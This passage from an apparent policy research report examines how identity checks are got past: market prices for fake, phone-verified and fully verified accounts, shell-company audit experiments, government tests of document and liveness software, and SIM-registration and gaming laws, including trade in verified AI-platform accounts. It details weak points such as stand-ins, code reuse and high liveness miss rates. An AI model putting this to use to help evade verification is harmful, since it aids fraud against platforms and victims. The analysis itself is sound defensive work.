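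Twitter and Google raised the cost of accounts in different ways. Twitter shut down accounts that merchants had already made, so more purchases failed, but listed prices did not change. Google took away a cheap input, which made every new account more expensive to produce and raised listed prices.

The Google data also show how reuse lowers the cost of a verified account. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses the 2014 prices because, to its authors' knowledge, no other peer-reviewed study reports the prices of codes and SIM cards together with observed reuse for a real system. Codes cost $140 per thousand, or 14 cents each, and each one verified a single account. SIM cards cost $140 to $420 per thousand, or 14 to 42 cents each, but merchants used them repeatedly, and 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a number. At five accounts per card, the card adds 2.8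 to 8.4 cents to the cost of each account, less than the price of a code. A limit of one account per number would have raised this cost fivefold, but to no more than 42 cents.

Repeat checks might have been more effective. According to the slides, merchants used a phone number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. If they had lost access after that hour, most of them would not have received a second code sent a week later.

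### What has changed since

These purchases are more than a decade old, and the platforms have changed their defences many times since, but the price of getting past a phone check is much the same. During the Twitter study, Thomas and colleagues saw advertisements offering phone verification for 10 to 15 cents in very large orders and 25 cents in smaller ones. The Cambridge averages for the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia run from 8 to 26 cents, and a decade of inflation makes those prices lower in real terms. The figures come from different countries and vendors, so the comparison is rough, but nothing suggests that getting past a phone check has become much more expensive.

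Supply has since grown. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied disposable phone numbers, which let people receive messages without using a personal number. The use of these numbers to create fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year to millions since the previous measurement in 2018. Nearly 80% of the messages in the dataset contained a one-time code, and the senders included banks and governments. Some of the sites offering the numbers appeared to have strong ties to markets for phone-verified accounts. In August 2026 the security company DomainTools reported in *SecuritySnack* that websites selling accounts had kept expanding since its previous survey in December 2024. DomainTools blames email providers in particular, because nearly every other service, including AI platforms, accepts an email address as the first step in signing up.

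Platforms still differ in how well they remove fake accounts after use. For *Social Media Manipulation 2024*, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake engagement and then tracked the accounts that supplied it. Most platforms struggled to remove these accounts, while X removed half of those the researchers had identified. That is far above the 8% that Twitter caught in 2013, but the 2013 accounts were idle, and accounts that post and click are easier to detect.

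### Bank and exchange accounts

Prices rise steeply for accounts that have passed a full identity check. In 2023 a price index from the security company Privacy Affairs listed verified accounts at crypto exchanges and similar services, according to Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web*. The cheapest, which had passed only the first level of verification at one exchange, cost $20. Others cost $85, $300 and $410. An account at a large American exchange cost $1,170, and one at a German online bank cost even more.

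Resistant AI, a company that investigates document and account fraud, later assembled a larger collection. The average account in its data cost about $350, according to RegTech Analyst. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) reports that Resistant AI found about 3,000 offers on 100 websites, and more than 150,000 in one month on 55 channels of the messaging app Telegram. Those offers covered more than 3,000 companies. But offers are free to post, and sellers can repeat them every day or advertise accounts that don't exist, so the number of accounts may be far smaller.

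Records of actual sales are scarce, and they point to a smaller trade. The blockchain security company CertiK searched 300 dark-web markets for verified exchange accounts and found advertisements on only 4% of them (*KYC'd Wallet Sales on Dark Net Markets*). Only one seller had a substantial record, with more than 100 sales and 37 reviews, and only some of those reviews mentioned verified accounts. CertiK concluded that this part of the market was probably too small to matter much to crypto fraud overall. This does not rule out a larger trade elsewhere, because CertiK expected most sales to take place on Telegram and Discord, where outsiders can see little except the advertisements. The dark-web markets also display sales and reviews.

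Resistant AI completed one purchase. The seller first proposed an escrow, in which a third party holds the money, then settled for half in advance and half on delivery. After the first payment the seller stalled for about two hours, and the researchers began to think they had been robbed. The seller then sent the account's login, the documents used to open it, and access to the linked email account. The documents were fake and the company named in them did not exist, but the account worked.

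This purchase shows that some of the offers are real, but not how many. The account was opened with forged papers, so a "verified" account need not involve a lender. Buyers pay for an account that works and may not care how the seller got it. As long as forgers can open accounts cheaply, sellers of rented identities have to compete with them on price. If better document and face checks shut out the forgers, the price should rise towards what lenders and brokers need to receive.

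Mule accounts are part of the same trade. Sellers offer verified bank accounts alongside payment wallets, exchange accounts and complete laundering services, according to a report by the threat intelligence company KELA, summarised in VPNCentral's *Telegram channels are turning verified bank and fintech accounts into money mule marketplaces*. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Mekong Risk Monitor Issue 2* (2026) describes launderers using both company and personal accounts.

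The $350 average is only a rough guide to what such accounts cost, because a mule account's value depends on how much money can pass through it before the bank freezes it. Two accounts that passed the same identity check can therefore sell for very different prices. Nobody appears to have published a series of completed purchases of mule accounts like those in the Twitter and Google studies.

### How much each check adds

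| What the account or code had to pass | Price each | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter sign-up without email confirmation, 2012–13 | 3 cents on average | Paid | Thomas and colleagues (2013) |
| Twitter sign-up with email confirmation, 2012–13 | 4.7 cents on average | Paid | Thomas and colleagues (2013) |
| Facebook sign-up without a phone check, 2012–13 | 10 cents | Asking | Thomas and colleagues (2013) |
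| Facebook sign-up with a phone check, 2012–13 | $0.45 to $1.50 | Asking | Thomas and colleagues (2013) |
| Google sign-up with a phone check, published 2014 | 8.5 to 50 cents | Paid | Thomas and colleagues (2014) |
| Phone code alone, 2024–25 | $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan | Asking | University of Cambridge |
| Identity check at a crypto exchange or similar service, 2023 | $20 to $1,170 | Asking | Protos |
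| Identity check at a range of companies, 2025 | About $350 on average | Asking | RegTech Analyst |

Comparing accounts at the same service with and without a check is the most reliable way to measure what the check adds to the price. On Twitter, email confirmation raised the price by 56%, or 1.7 cents. On Facebook, phone-verified accounts were 4.5 to 15 times the price of those without a phone check, although the researchers had no permission to buy Facebook accounts and could not confirm that the offers were genuine. Thomas and colleagues also say that a phone check made accounts up to 150 times more expensive. That figure seems to come from comparing the most expensive phone-verified Facebook account with the cheapest Twitter account, so it includes the price difference between the two services.

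The price jump from a phone check to a full identity check is much larger, with a verified account at $350 costing about 1,350 times as much as an American phone code. But much of that difference may be unrelated to the check. A bank account can receive stolen money and a Shopify account usually can't, so criminals would pay more for the bank account even if both were equally easy to open. Prices can differ widely even when the check is nominally the same, as WhatsApp codes cost more than twelve times as much as Shopify codes.

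These price lists give a single price for a verified account, with no separate prices for the identity document and the live face check. *SoK* (2023), a study of ways to tell real users from fake ones, does price some components separately, at $200 for a fake ID, $25 to $300 for a fraudulent payment card and $1,494 to $14,800 a year for a rented address. These figures are assumptions in a model of a foreign adversary who must supply 6,200 fake users, and they cover the costs of forging identities, not of borrowing them from willing people. The trade in World ID credentials is a closer measure of the price of a live person's participation, because enrolment requires an iris scan.

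### From prices to deterrence

Prices are a fair guide to what an ordinary buyer would have to spend. $10,000 would buy about 38,000 American phone codes but only 28 or 29 verified accounts at the average asking price. A full identity check is therefore a serious obstacle for a bulk user, but many one-time users could afford to get past it.

Estimating how many people a price deters is much harder. It requires knowing how many accounts people buy at different prices, and the Cambridge index records stock but not sales. Thomas and colleagues estimated sales in the Twitter market, where the 27 merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year, but asking prices there stayed almost flat, so the data don't show how buyers would respond to a rise. The price of Google accounts fell and recovered because supply changed, but the published figures don't show how much abuse changed with it.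 In the election data, a rise in demand probably pushed up the price, which is little help in estimating how many buyers a higher price would deter.

Asking prices also leave out the risk of being cheated, which is greatest for new buyers. Thomas and colleagues placed a small test order with each merchant before buying in bulk, and dropped those who disappointed them. Regular buyers can do the same. Resistant AI reports in FinTech Global's *Inside the fraud economy* (2026) that many sellers depend on repeat customers and work hard to seem trustworthy. A one-time buyer has no history with any seller and gives the seller little reason to expect another order. If half the sellers available to that buyer are swindlers, an account listed at $350 costs $700 on average, and the buyer has to be willing to lose money and try again.

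This partly offsets the advantage that one-time users have in the cost model, but only for those who have to deal with strangers. Someone who borrows an account from a friend or relative may pay nothing, and the loan would not appear in any price index or test purchase.

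## Controlled tests of the checks themselves

A test purchase shows that an account got through a check, but not how many other attempts failed. In a controlled test, researchers choose who or what to submit to the check, so they can count both passes and failures. Political scientists have run such tests on firms and banks that must identify their customers, and US government agencies have run them on software that examines documents and faces.

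### Asking for an anonymous company

The best-known test of firms concerns shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Specialised firms set them up within days for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Rules from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, require these firms to establish who will really own the company. If the firm doesn't ask, investigators will find it very hard to identify the owner later.

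For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit legal liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. Every email asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The team wrote again to firms that had not replied after about a week, and asked specifically about documents if a reply did not mention them. They approached each firm twice, at least three months apart.

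A firm complied fully if it demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. It complied partially if an uncertified copy was enough. A firm that offered to set up the company without any identification did not comply.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,146 of these approaches, made around 2010 and 2011. About 61% received no reply. Firms refused 747 requests and offered a company without asking for any identification in 616 cases, or 22% of replies. In roughly another quarter of replies, firms asked only for an uncertified copy of identification, so almost half of replies fell short of the international standard.

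A firm's silence is hard to interpret, because the firm may be ignoring a foreign stranger who looks suspicious or may never take foreign clients. The team therefore also calculated the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer that didn't require identification. If 5% of approaches produce such an offer, the count is 20. The count treats silence as compliance, which favors the firms, but the worldwide figure was still only about 11. The true count could be higher, because some firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale.

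### Rich countries and risky customers

The count was about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 12 in developing countries. In offshore financial centres, which have a reputation for secrecy, it was more than 25. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues likewise found that firms in OECD countries were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries.

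American firms seldom replied to the emails, probably because many serve only domestic clients. But of their 660 replies, 274 offered a company without identification, only 62 asked for a photo ID of any kind, and the rest were refusals.

One explanation is that large economies had pressed offshore centres to adopt stricter laws than their own. When Findley and colleagues compared the firms' behaviour with the laws in force in 2010, stricter jurisdictions tended to have more compliant firms. But the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation, and American firms were much less careful than American law would suggest. FATF's country ratings were an even worse guide. Sharman (2014), in a guest post also titled *Global Shell Games*, reports almost no correspondence between a country's rating and its firms' behaviour. A company that used those ratings to decide which customers needed extra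 scrutiny could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

The team also wanted to know whether firms were more careful with customers who looked dangerous. They assigned different emails to firms at random, so that any consistent difference in the replies would be due to the email. The low-risk customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Another worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country. A third came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Other emails mentioned the rules or offered extra money for confidentiality. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, give the results, as shares of all emails sent:

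| Email | No reply, firms outside the US | Offer without ID, firms outside the US | No reply, US firms | Offer without ID, US firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 44.9% | 8.7% | 72.6% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.9% | 78.2% | 10.1% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 5.4% | 82.2% | 5.7% |
| Mentions FATF rules | 48.6% | 9.0% | 76.0% | 9.8% |
| Offers to pay extra | 49.9% | 6.0% | Not tried | Not tried |
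| Says the US tax authority enforces the rules | Not tried | Not tried | 79.9% | 7.6% |

The customer who looked corrupt got fewer replies than the low-risk one, but about as many offers per email to set up a company without identification. Firms were warier of the possible terrorist financier, mostly by not replying, but still made that customer 55 such offers. Among firms outside the United States that did reply, 13% offered the possible terrorist financier a company without identification, compared with 16% for the low-risk customer.

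Reminding firms of the international rules made little difference. American firms were less likely to offer service without identification when the customer falsely claimed that the tax authority enforced the rules. But the share demanding certified identification stayed at 0.4%, so the threat mainly discouraged firms from dealing with the customer. Offering extra money did not make firms more willing to provide anonymity, perhaps because the offer looked suspicious.

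### The second round and the test on banks

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with just over 5,400 approaches. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, fully compliant replies fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The pool of firms had changed, partly because the researchers had searched more thoroughly, so they put little weight on the small rise in offers. But they found no sign of improvement after a decade in which governments had introduced stricter rules.

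The main reform in that decade was the public register of company owners, which Britain and the European Union promoted. Findley and colleagues point out that owners had to declare themselves on these registers but did not have to provide proof. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The experiment counted only demands for identity documents, so it could not detect any benefit from these registers.

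A related experiment tested whether banks were more careful. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally set up twelve companies and used them to ask 12,000 banks and other financial firms for corporate accounts. The companies' countries of registration and the wording of the emails suggested different risks, including corruption, terrorist financing and tax evasion, though some companies looked harmless. Banks are supposed to scrutinize riskier customers more closely, and scholars the team surveyed expected them to do so.

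The risk made almost no difference to banks' willingness to offer an account, and neither did the money at stake, even though the companies' stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), reports that banks differentiated only marginally, if at all, in how often they replied, offered their services or properly identified the owners.

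A bank that weighed profit against risk should have responded to at least one of them. Findley and colleagues think instead that staff follow a standard routine for new corporate customers, which leaves little room for judging each one. This fits the results, though the experiment didn't observe how staff decided. They also cite a British regulator's finding that more than half of the banks it surveyed had not made the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some explained that the customers were "very nice". Those banks had judged their customers, though wrongly, so routine cannot be the whole explanation.

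### Why organisations are a weak point

These experiments matter for any service that grants access to organisations, including vetted-access programmes for AI models. One proposed check for these programmes is to confirm an organisation's legal status. A shell company would pass, because its registration is genuine. Like a rented identity, it puts a real name on an account that someone else controls. According to Sharman, a 2011 review of 213 major corruption cases found that 150 involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

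The experiment on banks gives little support for assuming that a bank has investigated the companies that hold accounts with it. A provider that treats a bank account as further evidence that a company is sound relies on that assumption. If the bank in turn relied on the firm that formed the company, then the firm, the bank and the provider could all accept the company as a customer without any of them knowing who controls it.

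The experiment counted a firm as fully compliant if it demanded a certified passport, but the passport could belong to a nominee, someone named as the owner on another person's behalf. A nominee does for a company what an identity lender does for an individual. Checking the staff who will use the service and the work they do would reveal more than rechecking the company's registration papers.

### Testing documents and faces

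Software makes many of the decisions when individuals verify their identity online. The document check, the face comparison and the liveness check can each fail by accepting a fake or an impostor, or by rejecting a genuine user. Vendors can usually reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. Neither error rate means much alone, because a system could avoid accepting any fakes by rejecting everyone.

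The US Department of Homeland Security tested these checks separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set a threshold (the minimum standard) and a stricter goal for each kind of error. Sixteen vendors entered the face-matching test, which used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals, but three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users. The median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. The better systems still made few such errors. The vendor Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by similar impostors.

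Most vendors did worse on documents and liveness. The table uses figures from two Biometric Update articles on the rally, *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. A passive liveness system analyses images the user has already taken, while an active one prompts the user to do something, such as blink or move their head.

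| Part of the check | Systems tested | Caught enough fakes | Accepted enough genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The document test used identity cards from Maryland and California, and fraudulent ones supplied with the help of a government laboratory. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Microblink reports much lower error rates for its system, which accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, and says it was the only vendor to meet every threshold.

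The spread was just as wide in liveness detection. The best passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. In the department's previous round, one system missed 88% of attacks that used a screen or a printout, although the median miss rate was only 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Without knowing the vendor and the settings, we can therefore tell very little about how much protection a provider's liveness check gives.

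Results also depend on the conditions in which people take their selfies. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on images of 634 volunteers, using three models of smartphone. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, the average rejection rate was 4%. It rose to 8% when an app took the picture automatically and to 14% in dim light. Some systems did much worse in dim light. One rejected nobody in office lighting, but in dim light it rejected 66% of volunteers on one phone and 4% on another. Only one of the nine kept its rejection rate below 3% on every phone in all three settings.

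Errors add up when a user has to pass every check. Three checks that each reject 5% of genuine users would together reject about 14%, if their errors were independent. The US General Services Administration measured the combined effect by recruiting 3,991 people to try five commercial products on their own devices. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One product also rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. The study did not include impostors, so it cannot show whether the products that rejected more people were also more secure.

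### What the rejected selfies leave out

Laboratories choose their own fakes, which may differ from what criminals use. Persona's data on more than 27 million rejected selfies come from real customers and give a better idea of what attackers try. Among attempts that replaced the camera's stream, about 2.8 million used footage without AI-generated content and 952,000 used AI. Persona suspects that attackers prefer footage of real people because it avoids checks designed to detect AI. In early 2025 the company shared reports of sellers offering a person's video selfies, details and documents for $12.

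The number of rejections doesn't show how many attackers got through. Persona's 27 million rejections would mean about 270,000 successes if it caught 99% of fraudulent attempts, and 3 million if it caught 90%. Some of the rejected users may not have been attackers. Persona excluded failures caused by poor lighting or image quality but counted every remaining rejection as fraud. Its clients also set their own thresholds, so a selfie that one company rejected might have passed at another.

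### Lenders count as genuine users

In all these tests of documents and faces, a lender who takes the check in person counts as a genuine user. Fatima and colleagues define an error as the rejection of a genuine person who matches their document, so if a product somehow recognised a lender and refused to enrol them, the refusal would count as an error.

The rejection rates for genuine users are therefore a rough estimate of f, the share of lenders' attempts that fail in the cost model. At the earlier example's $40 per attempt, a working account would cost about $45 if the check rejected 10.5% of genuine users, and about $48 if it rejected 15.8%. Even with the product that rejected more than half of genuine users, the cost would be only about $85. If an attempt with a fake also cost $40 and the check missed 1.7% of fakes, a working account would cost about $2,350. So better detection of fakes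 can make forgery very expensive while hardly affecting the cost of rental. Rejecting fewer honest users makes rental slightly cheaper, because lenders also pass more often.

The official test closest to identity sharing is NIST's *FATE MORPH*, which tests whether software can detect morphs. These are photos that blend two faces so that both people match the same picture. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that the most accurate face-recognition systems remain highly vulnerable to morphs, even though their other errors have fallen sharply over seven years. One of the best morph detectors catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. But a morph is an altered image, so software can look for signs of the alteration.

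None of these evaluations used consenting stand-ins, people who pass the check themselves and then hand the account to someone else. Vendors' field data don't provide this evidence either. In *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, an article on the trade in verified Claude accounts, Antipov (2026) notes that it is unknown how effectively Persona's service detects stand-ins. Test purchases do follow accounts after a sale, but the buyer often can't tell whether a consenting stand-in opened them.

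A useful test would have to continue after enrolment. Researchers could ask volunteers to verify themselves, have a random half pass their accounts to other people, and see whether the provider could tell which accounts had changed hands. They could also measure how long accounts lasted and how many honest users the provider wrongly accused. To test repeat checks, they would need two versions of the experiment, one with the original volunteers still available to show their faces and one without.

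## Before and after: what happened when identity rules were tightened

A controlled test measures whether an identity check stops fakes, but governments usually tighten identity rules to reduce crime. Comparing crime before and after a rule changes isn't enough to show whether the rule worked, because crime also rises and falls for other reasons. A better method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among people the rule covers with the change among similar people it doesn't cover. If extortion falls by 10% in a country with a new rule and by 8% in a similar country without one, the rule probably accounts for only about two percentage points of the fall.

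Even a real fall may be smaller than it looks. Some of the activity may have moved to another service or country, and some may continue at a higher price. Most identity laws have not been tested in a way that could distinguish these outcomes.

### Mexico's two phone registers

Many countries require customers to prove their identity before a SIM card will work. Most do so to fight crime and terrorism, according to *Mandatory registration* (2016), a report from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Police who find a number used in a crime can look up a name, and criminals who know this should be more careful. This works only if the registered person is the one making the calls.

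Mexico passed a SIM registration law in 2009 and repealed it three years later, according to Privacy International's *SIM card registration*. The most quoted result comes from *From anonymity to accountability*, a blog post by Cerillion, which sells software to phone operators. The post reports that extortion rose by 40% while the register existed, and that criminals used up to 18 SIM cards in their schemes. It adds that Mexico dropped the law after finding that it neither guaranteed genuine data nor prevented crime.

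The 40% figure rules out the visible fall in extortion that the government had hoped for, but it doesn't show that the register made extortion worse. The figure has no comparison, and violent crime in Mexico was rising steeply in those years, so extortion might have risen just as much without a register.

Mexico's second attempt, in 2021, would have added biometric data, but the Supreme Court halted it, according to Biometric Update's *Another nation considers requiring biometrics for SIM cards*. In 2026 the country tried again, linking each line to its holder's CURP, the personal code used in the national population register. By late July people had registered 68 million lines, 40 million of them prepaid, but roughly another 40 million prepaid lines were still unregistered, according to El Imparcial's *Hay 68 millones de líneas registradas; Federación amplia registro hasta diciembre* (2026).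 The government extended the deadline to December. Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026) reports that 107.8 million lines had been registered by 5 December, more than the country's 103.2 million mobile users.

That is an impressive administrative result, but it measures coverage, not crime, and it is little evidence of who uses each line. Some customers learned that their operator had linked their line to their CURP without asking them. *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that the regulator had allowed this for lines on monthly contracts. When an operator registers a line from its own customer files, it adds a name without checking who holds the phone.

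The tighter rules seem to have pushed some users to foreign eSIMs, which are SIMs that a customer downloads instead of inserting. Thousands switched as the deadlines approached, even though foreign eSIMs can cost up to ten times as much as a local plan (El Imparcial's *Tras la imposición del registro obligatorio de celulares con CURP* (2026)). For these users, an unregistered connection became more expensive but remained available. Many of them probably disliked giving the government their data, so the switch doesn't show what extortionists did. A tenfold price is also less of a deterrent to someone who makes money from each call than to someone who wants to chat with relatives.

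Operators had deactivated 4.9 million lines by August, according to Medina's *Desactivan 4.9 millones de líneas de telefonía móvil en México* (2026). This figure is also hard to interpret, because many SIM cards are unused and deactivating those prevents no crime. El Imparcial's *Luego de que Sheinbaum impuso el registro obligatorio de celulares con CURP* (2026) puts the number of disused chips that might never be registered at 25 million.

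It is too early to say how the new register has affected extortion, because the last round of blocking is not until December. But the extension created a good experiment, because the regulator gave each unregistered prepaid line a deadline based on the last digit of its number (Forbes México, *Gobierno extiende plazo para registrar líneas telefónicas*, 2026). Numbers ending in 0 came first, in August (Gutiérrez, *Registro telefónico*, 2026). Since the last digit has nothing to do with whether the owner is a criminal, researchers could compare extortion calls from numbers whose deadline had passed with calls from numbers whose deadline had not. If calls from the first group fell, they would also have to check whether criminals had moved to numbers with later deadlines.

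### Registration in other countries

The Philippines passed its SIM registration law in 2022, a few months after President Duterte vetoed an earlier bill that also covered social media accounts, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. The country had about 120 million mobile users, 95% of them prepaid. The police expected the law to help against online crime. The Inquirer's *PNP*, which reported those expectations, cites an earlier survey in which 44% of Filipino consumers said fraudsters had targeted them within a three-month period.

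That survey is not a very good baseline because it covers digital fraud of every kind, so a scammer who moved from text messages to email or a chat app would still be counted. A fall in scam texts alone could overstate the reduction in fraud, because some scammers would only have changed channel. To show that registration reduced fraud, researchers would need to measure both scam texts and total digital fraud, and compare the trends with those in a country that had not changed its rules.

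African countries have produced more claims than measurements. Ghana's communications minister reported a noticeable drop in SIM-related fraud after biometric registration began, while Nigerians complained that kidnapping was still rampant during a similar exercise, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric SIM registration curbs crime in Ghana, not as effective in Nigeria*. The minister was promoting the programme, and the two accounts concern different crimes. SIM-related fraud is also the crime that registration is most likely to reduce, while kidnapping is one of the least likely to fall because a kidnapper can call from the victim's phone.

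Kenya had enforced SIM card registration for five years when ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, found that prisoners were still defrauding people of millions of shillings with unregistered or irregularly registered cards. In Pakistan, Privacy International reports, registration led to a black market in SIM cards and more identity fraud. Privacy International campaigns against such laws, so it has a reason to pick the worst cases, but the cost model would predict both outcomes, because someone will supply registered cards once they are worth more than unregistered ones.

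A register that deters nobody can still be useful if it helps the police find people after a crime. Nigeria links phone numbers to national identity numbers, so investigators can look up the number behind a ransom call. Yet one source in Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* knew of only three kidnapping investigations in which this had worked. The two agencies in charge have agreed to fix gaps in how they use the data, so poor administration may partly explain the low number.

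Cross-country reviews reach much the same conclusion. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* says there is no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. GSMA is not neutral, because it represents mobile operators, who pay for much of the work. But the law article *Missed connections* agrees that the evidence governments have offered is largely anecdotal, and says some case studies contradict it. Registration could still have an effect. Crime might have risen faster without it, and a small benefit would be easy to miss in national statistics. But so many countries have adopted these laws that a large benefit should have been visible somewhere.

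### People without documents

The harms are easier to identify. Around a billion people may have no formal identification, a particular problem for women and girls, according to GSMA figures in TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*. Under a registration rule, they can lose their phone lines and, in many countries, their access to mobile payments as a result. GSMA warns that refugees and other disadvantaged customers may be shut out.

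Many of them will ask a relative or neighbour to register a card for them. This kind of identity lending has a harmless reason, but it makes the register less useful to the police. If thousands of honest people use cards registered to someone else, an investigator can no longer treat a mismatch between a line's registered owner and its user as suspicious. It also gives brokers a respectable explanation for registering cards on behalf of others.

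Registers also create a risk for the people who comply. In 2022 a hacker advertised 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, including national identity numbers. A leak of such details from one register can help someone pass weaker identity checks elsewhere.

### Penalties for lenders and bans on equipment

A registration law asks more of everyone. Some governments have instead aimed at the people who supply accounts and at the equipment they use.

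Singapore has made it an offence to hand over a bank account, a SIM card, or a login for Singpass, the national digital identity, in circumstances that help criminals. Prosecutors had struggled to prove that money mules knew where the money came from, and the new offences make it harder for people who lend their accounts to escape liability by not asking. Thailand's 2023 emergency decree on technology crime punishes people who let others use their bank accounts or SIM cards. It also requires banks to suspend suspicious transactions and share information about them.

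In the cost model, heavier penalties have little effect while detection is rare. Making convictions easier can do more. Raising the chance of a $5,000 penalty from one in 1,000 to one in 50 would raise the expected penalty from $5 to $100. Publicity may matter as much as either, because a student who thinks of lending an account as a favour may stop on learning that it is a crime.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate that isolates the effect of these offences. Counts of arrested mules are a poor guide, since a new offence produces more arrests even if the number of mules is falling. A fall in scam counts could be due to other measures that both governments introduced at around the same time, such as faster freezing of accounts. Scammers can also take the money out through crypto exchanges or through mules in another country, in which case domestic mule accounts would fall with no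 benefit to victims. Thailand extended its decree to digital-asset businesses in 2025, which suggests that officials saw money moving there, though it doesn't show how much.

The UK ban on SIM farms makes it an offence to possess or supply one without a good reason. A SIM farm is a device that holds many SIM cards at once and can send texts or receive verification codes on all of them. The ban doesn't affect a person who lends a single phone, but it should make bulk supply more expensive and riskier.

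Researchers can use the Cambridge price index to test whether the ban works. If it does, British verification codes should become more expensive, or sellers' stock of them should shrink, compared with codes from countries without a ban. Buyers could still use foreign numbers on any platform that accepts them, so the worldwide price matters too. If that price doesn't change, the ban will have moved the trade abroad without reducing it.

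### China's limits on gaming by minors

The best-studied change in an identity rule is China's tightening of limits on online gaming by minors. In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it restricted them to 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players have to register with an official identity document, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. The obvious way for minors to evade the limits is to use an adult's account.

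*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming...* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of the 2019 rule using records of play. The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track playing time. They covered 7 billion hours of play, about 2.4 billion player profiles and more than a million games in China, over the 11 weeks before the rule took effect and the 11 weeks after.

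The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of profiles that played this much in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, which made heavy play 1.14 times as likely. Average playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change as practically important, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired. Heavy play rose by as much or more in many other places over the same weeks, including Russia, Poland and Sweden.

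They also followed 10,000 players individually and found no fall, even though they kept players who later seemed to be abroad, as someone using a VPN to disguise their location would. Play among Chinese players did not change significantly compared with play elsewhere in East Asia. At a reviewer's suggestion, they also looked at the weeks around the stricter 2021 rule and found that heavy play had risen from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles.

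### Why the null result says little about children

The records contain no ages. The rule covered only minors, and the games company Tencent said in 2020 that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games. If they also made up 6.4% of heavy players in the Unity data, and the rule had stopped all of them, the share of heavy players would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Ordinary variation was much larger. Depending on which week before the rule is compared with which week after, heavy play was 0.61 to 1.68 times as likely in the later week.

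The study therefore could hardly have detected even a perfectly effective rule, and no rule for minors could have produced a twofold fall. Tencent's figure may be too low, since a child on a parent's account probably counts as an adult, but doubling it would not change the conclusion. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults' play could have masked a fall among minors. They still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, but their data don't support it over the other.

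A second problem is that Unity's records come mostly from small companies, which may have ignored the rule. Large companies like Tencent were under more pressure to comply and reported that they did. If children left the big games for small ones that did not check, their play would have fallen in the games outside the data and risen in those inside it. It is therefore important that the paper's full title limits the finding to one segment of the industry.

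### Studies that ask the players

Later studies have data on age, and most find that minors played less after 2021. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) has the strongest design. It uses a national household survey to compare minors with young adults before and after the rule. An earlier version of the paper gives estimates for high-school students aged 16 to 19. The share who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points more among minors than among adults, from an initial 58%. Daily gaming fell by 8 or 9 points from 24%, though this result is less certain. Total internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, or roughly a fifth.

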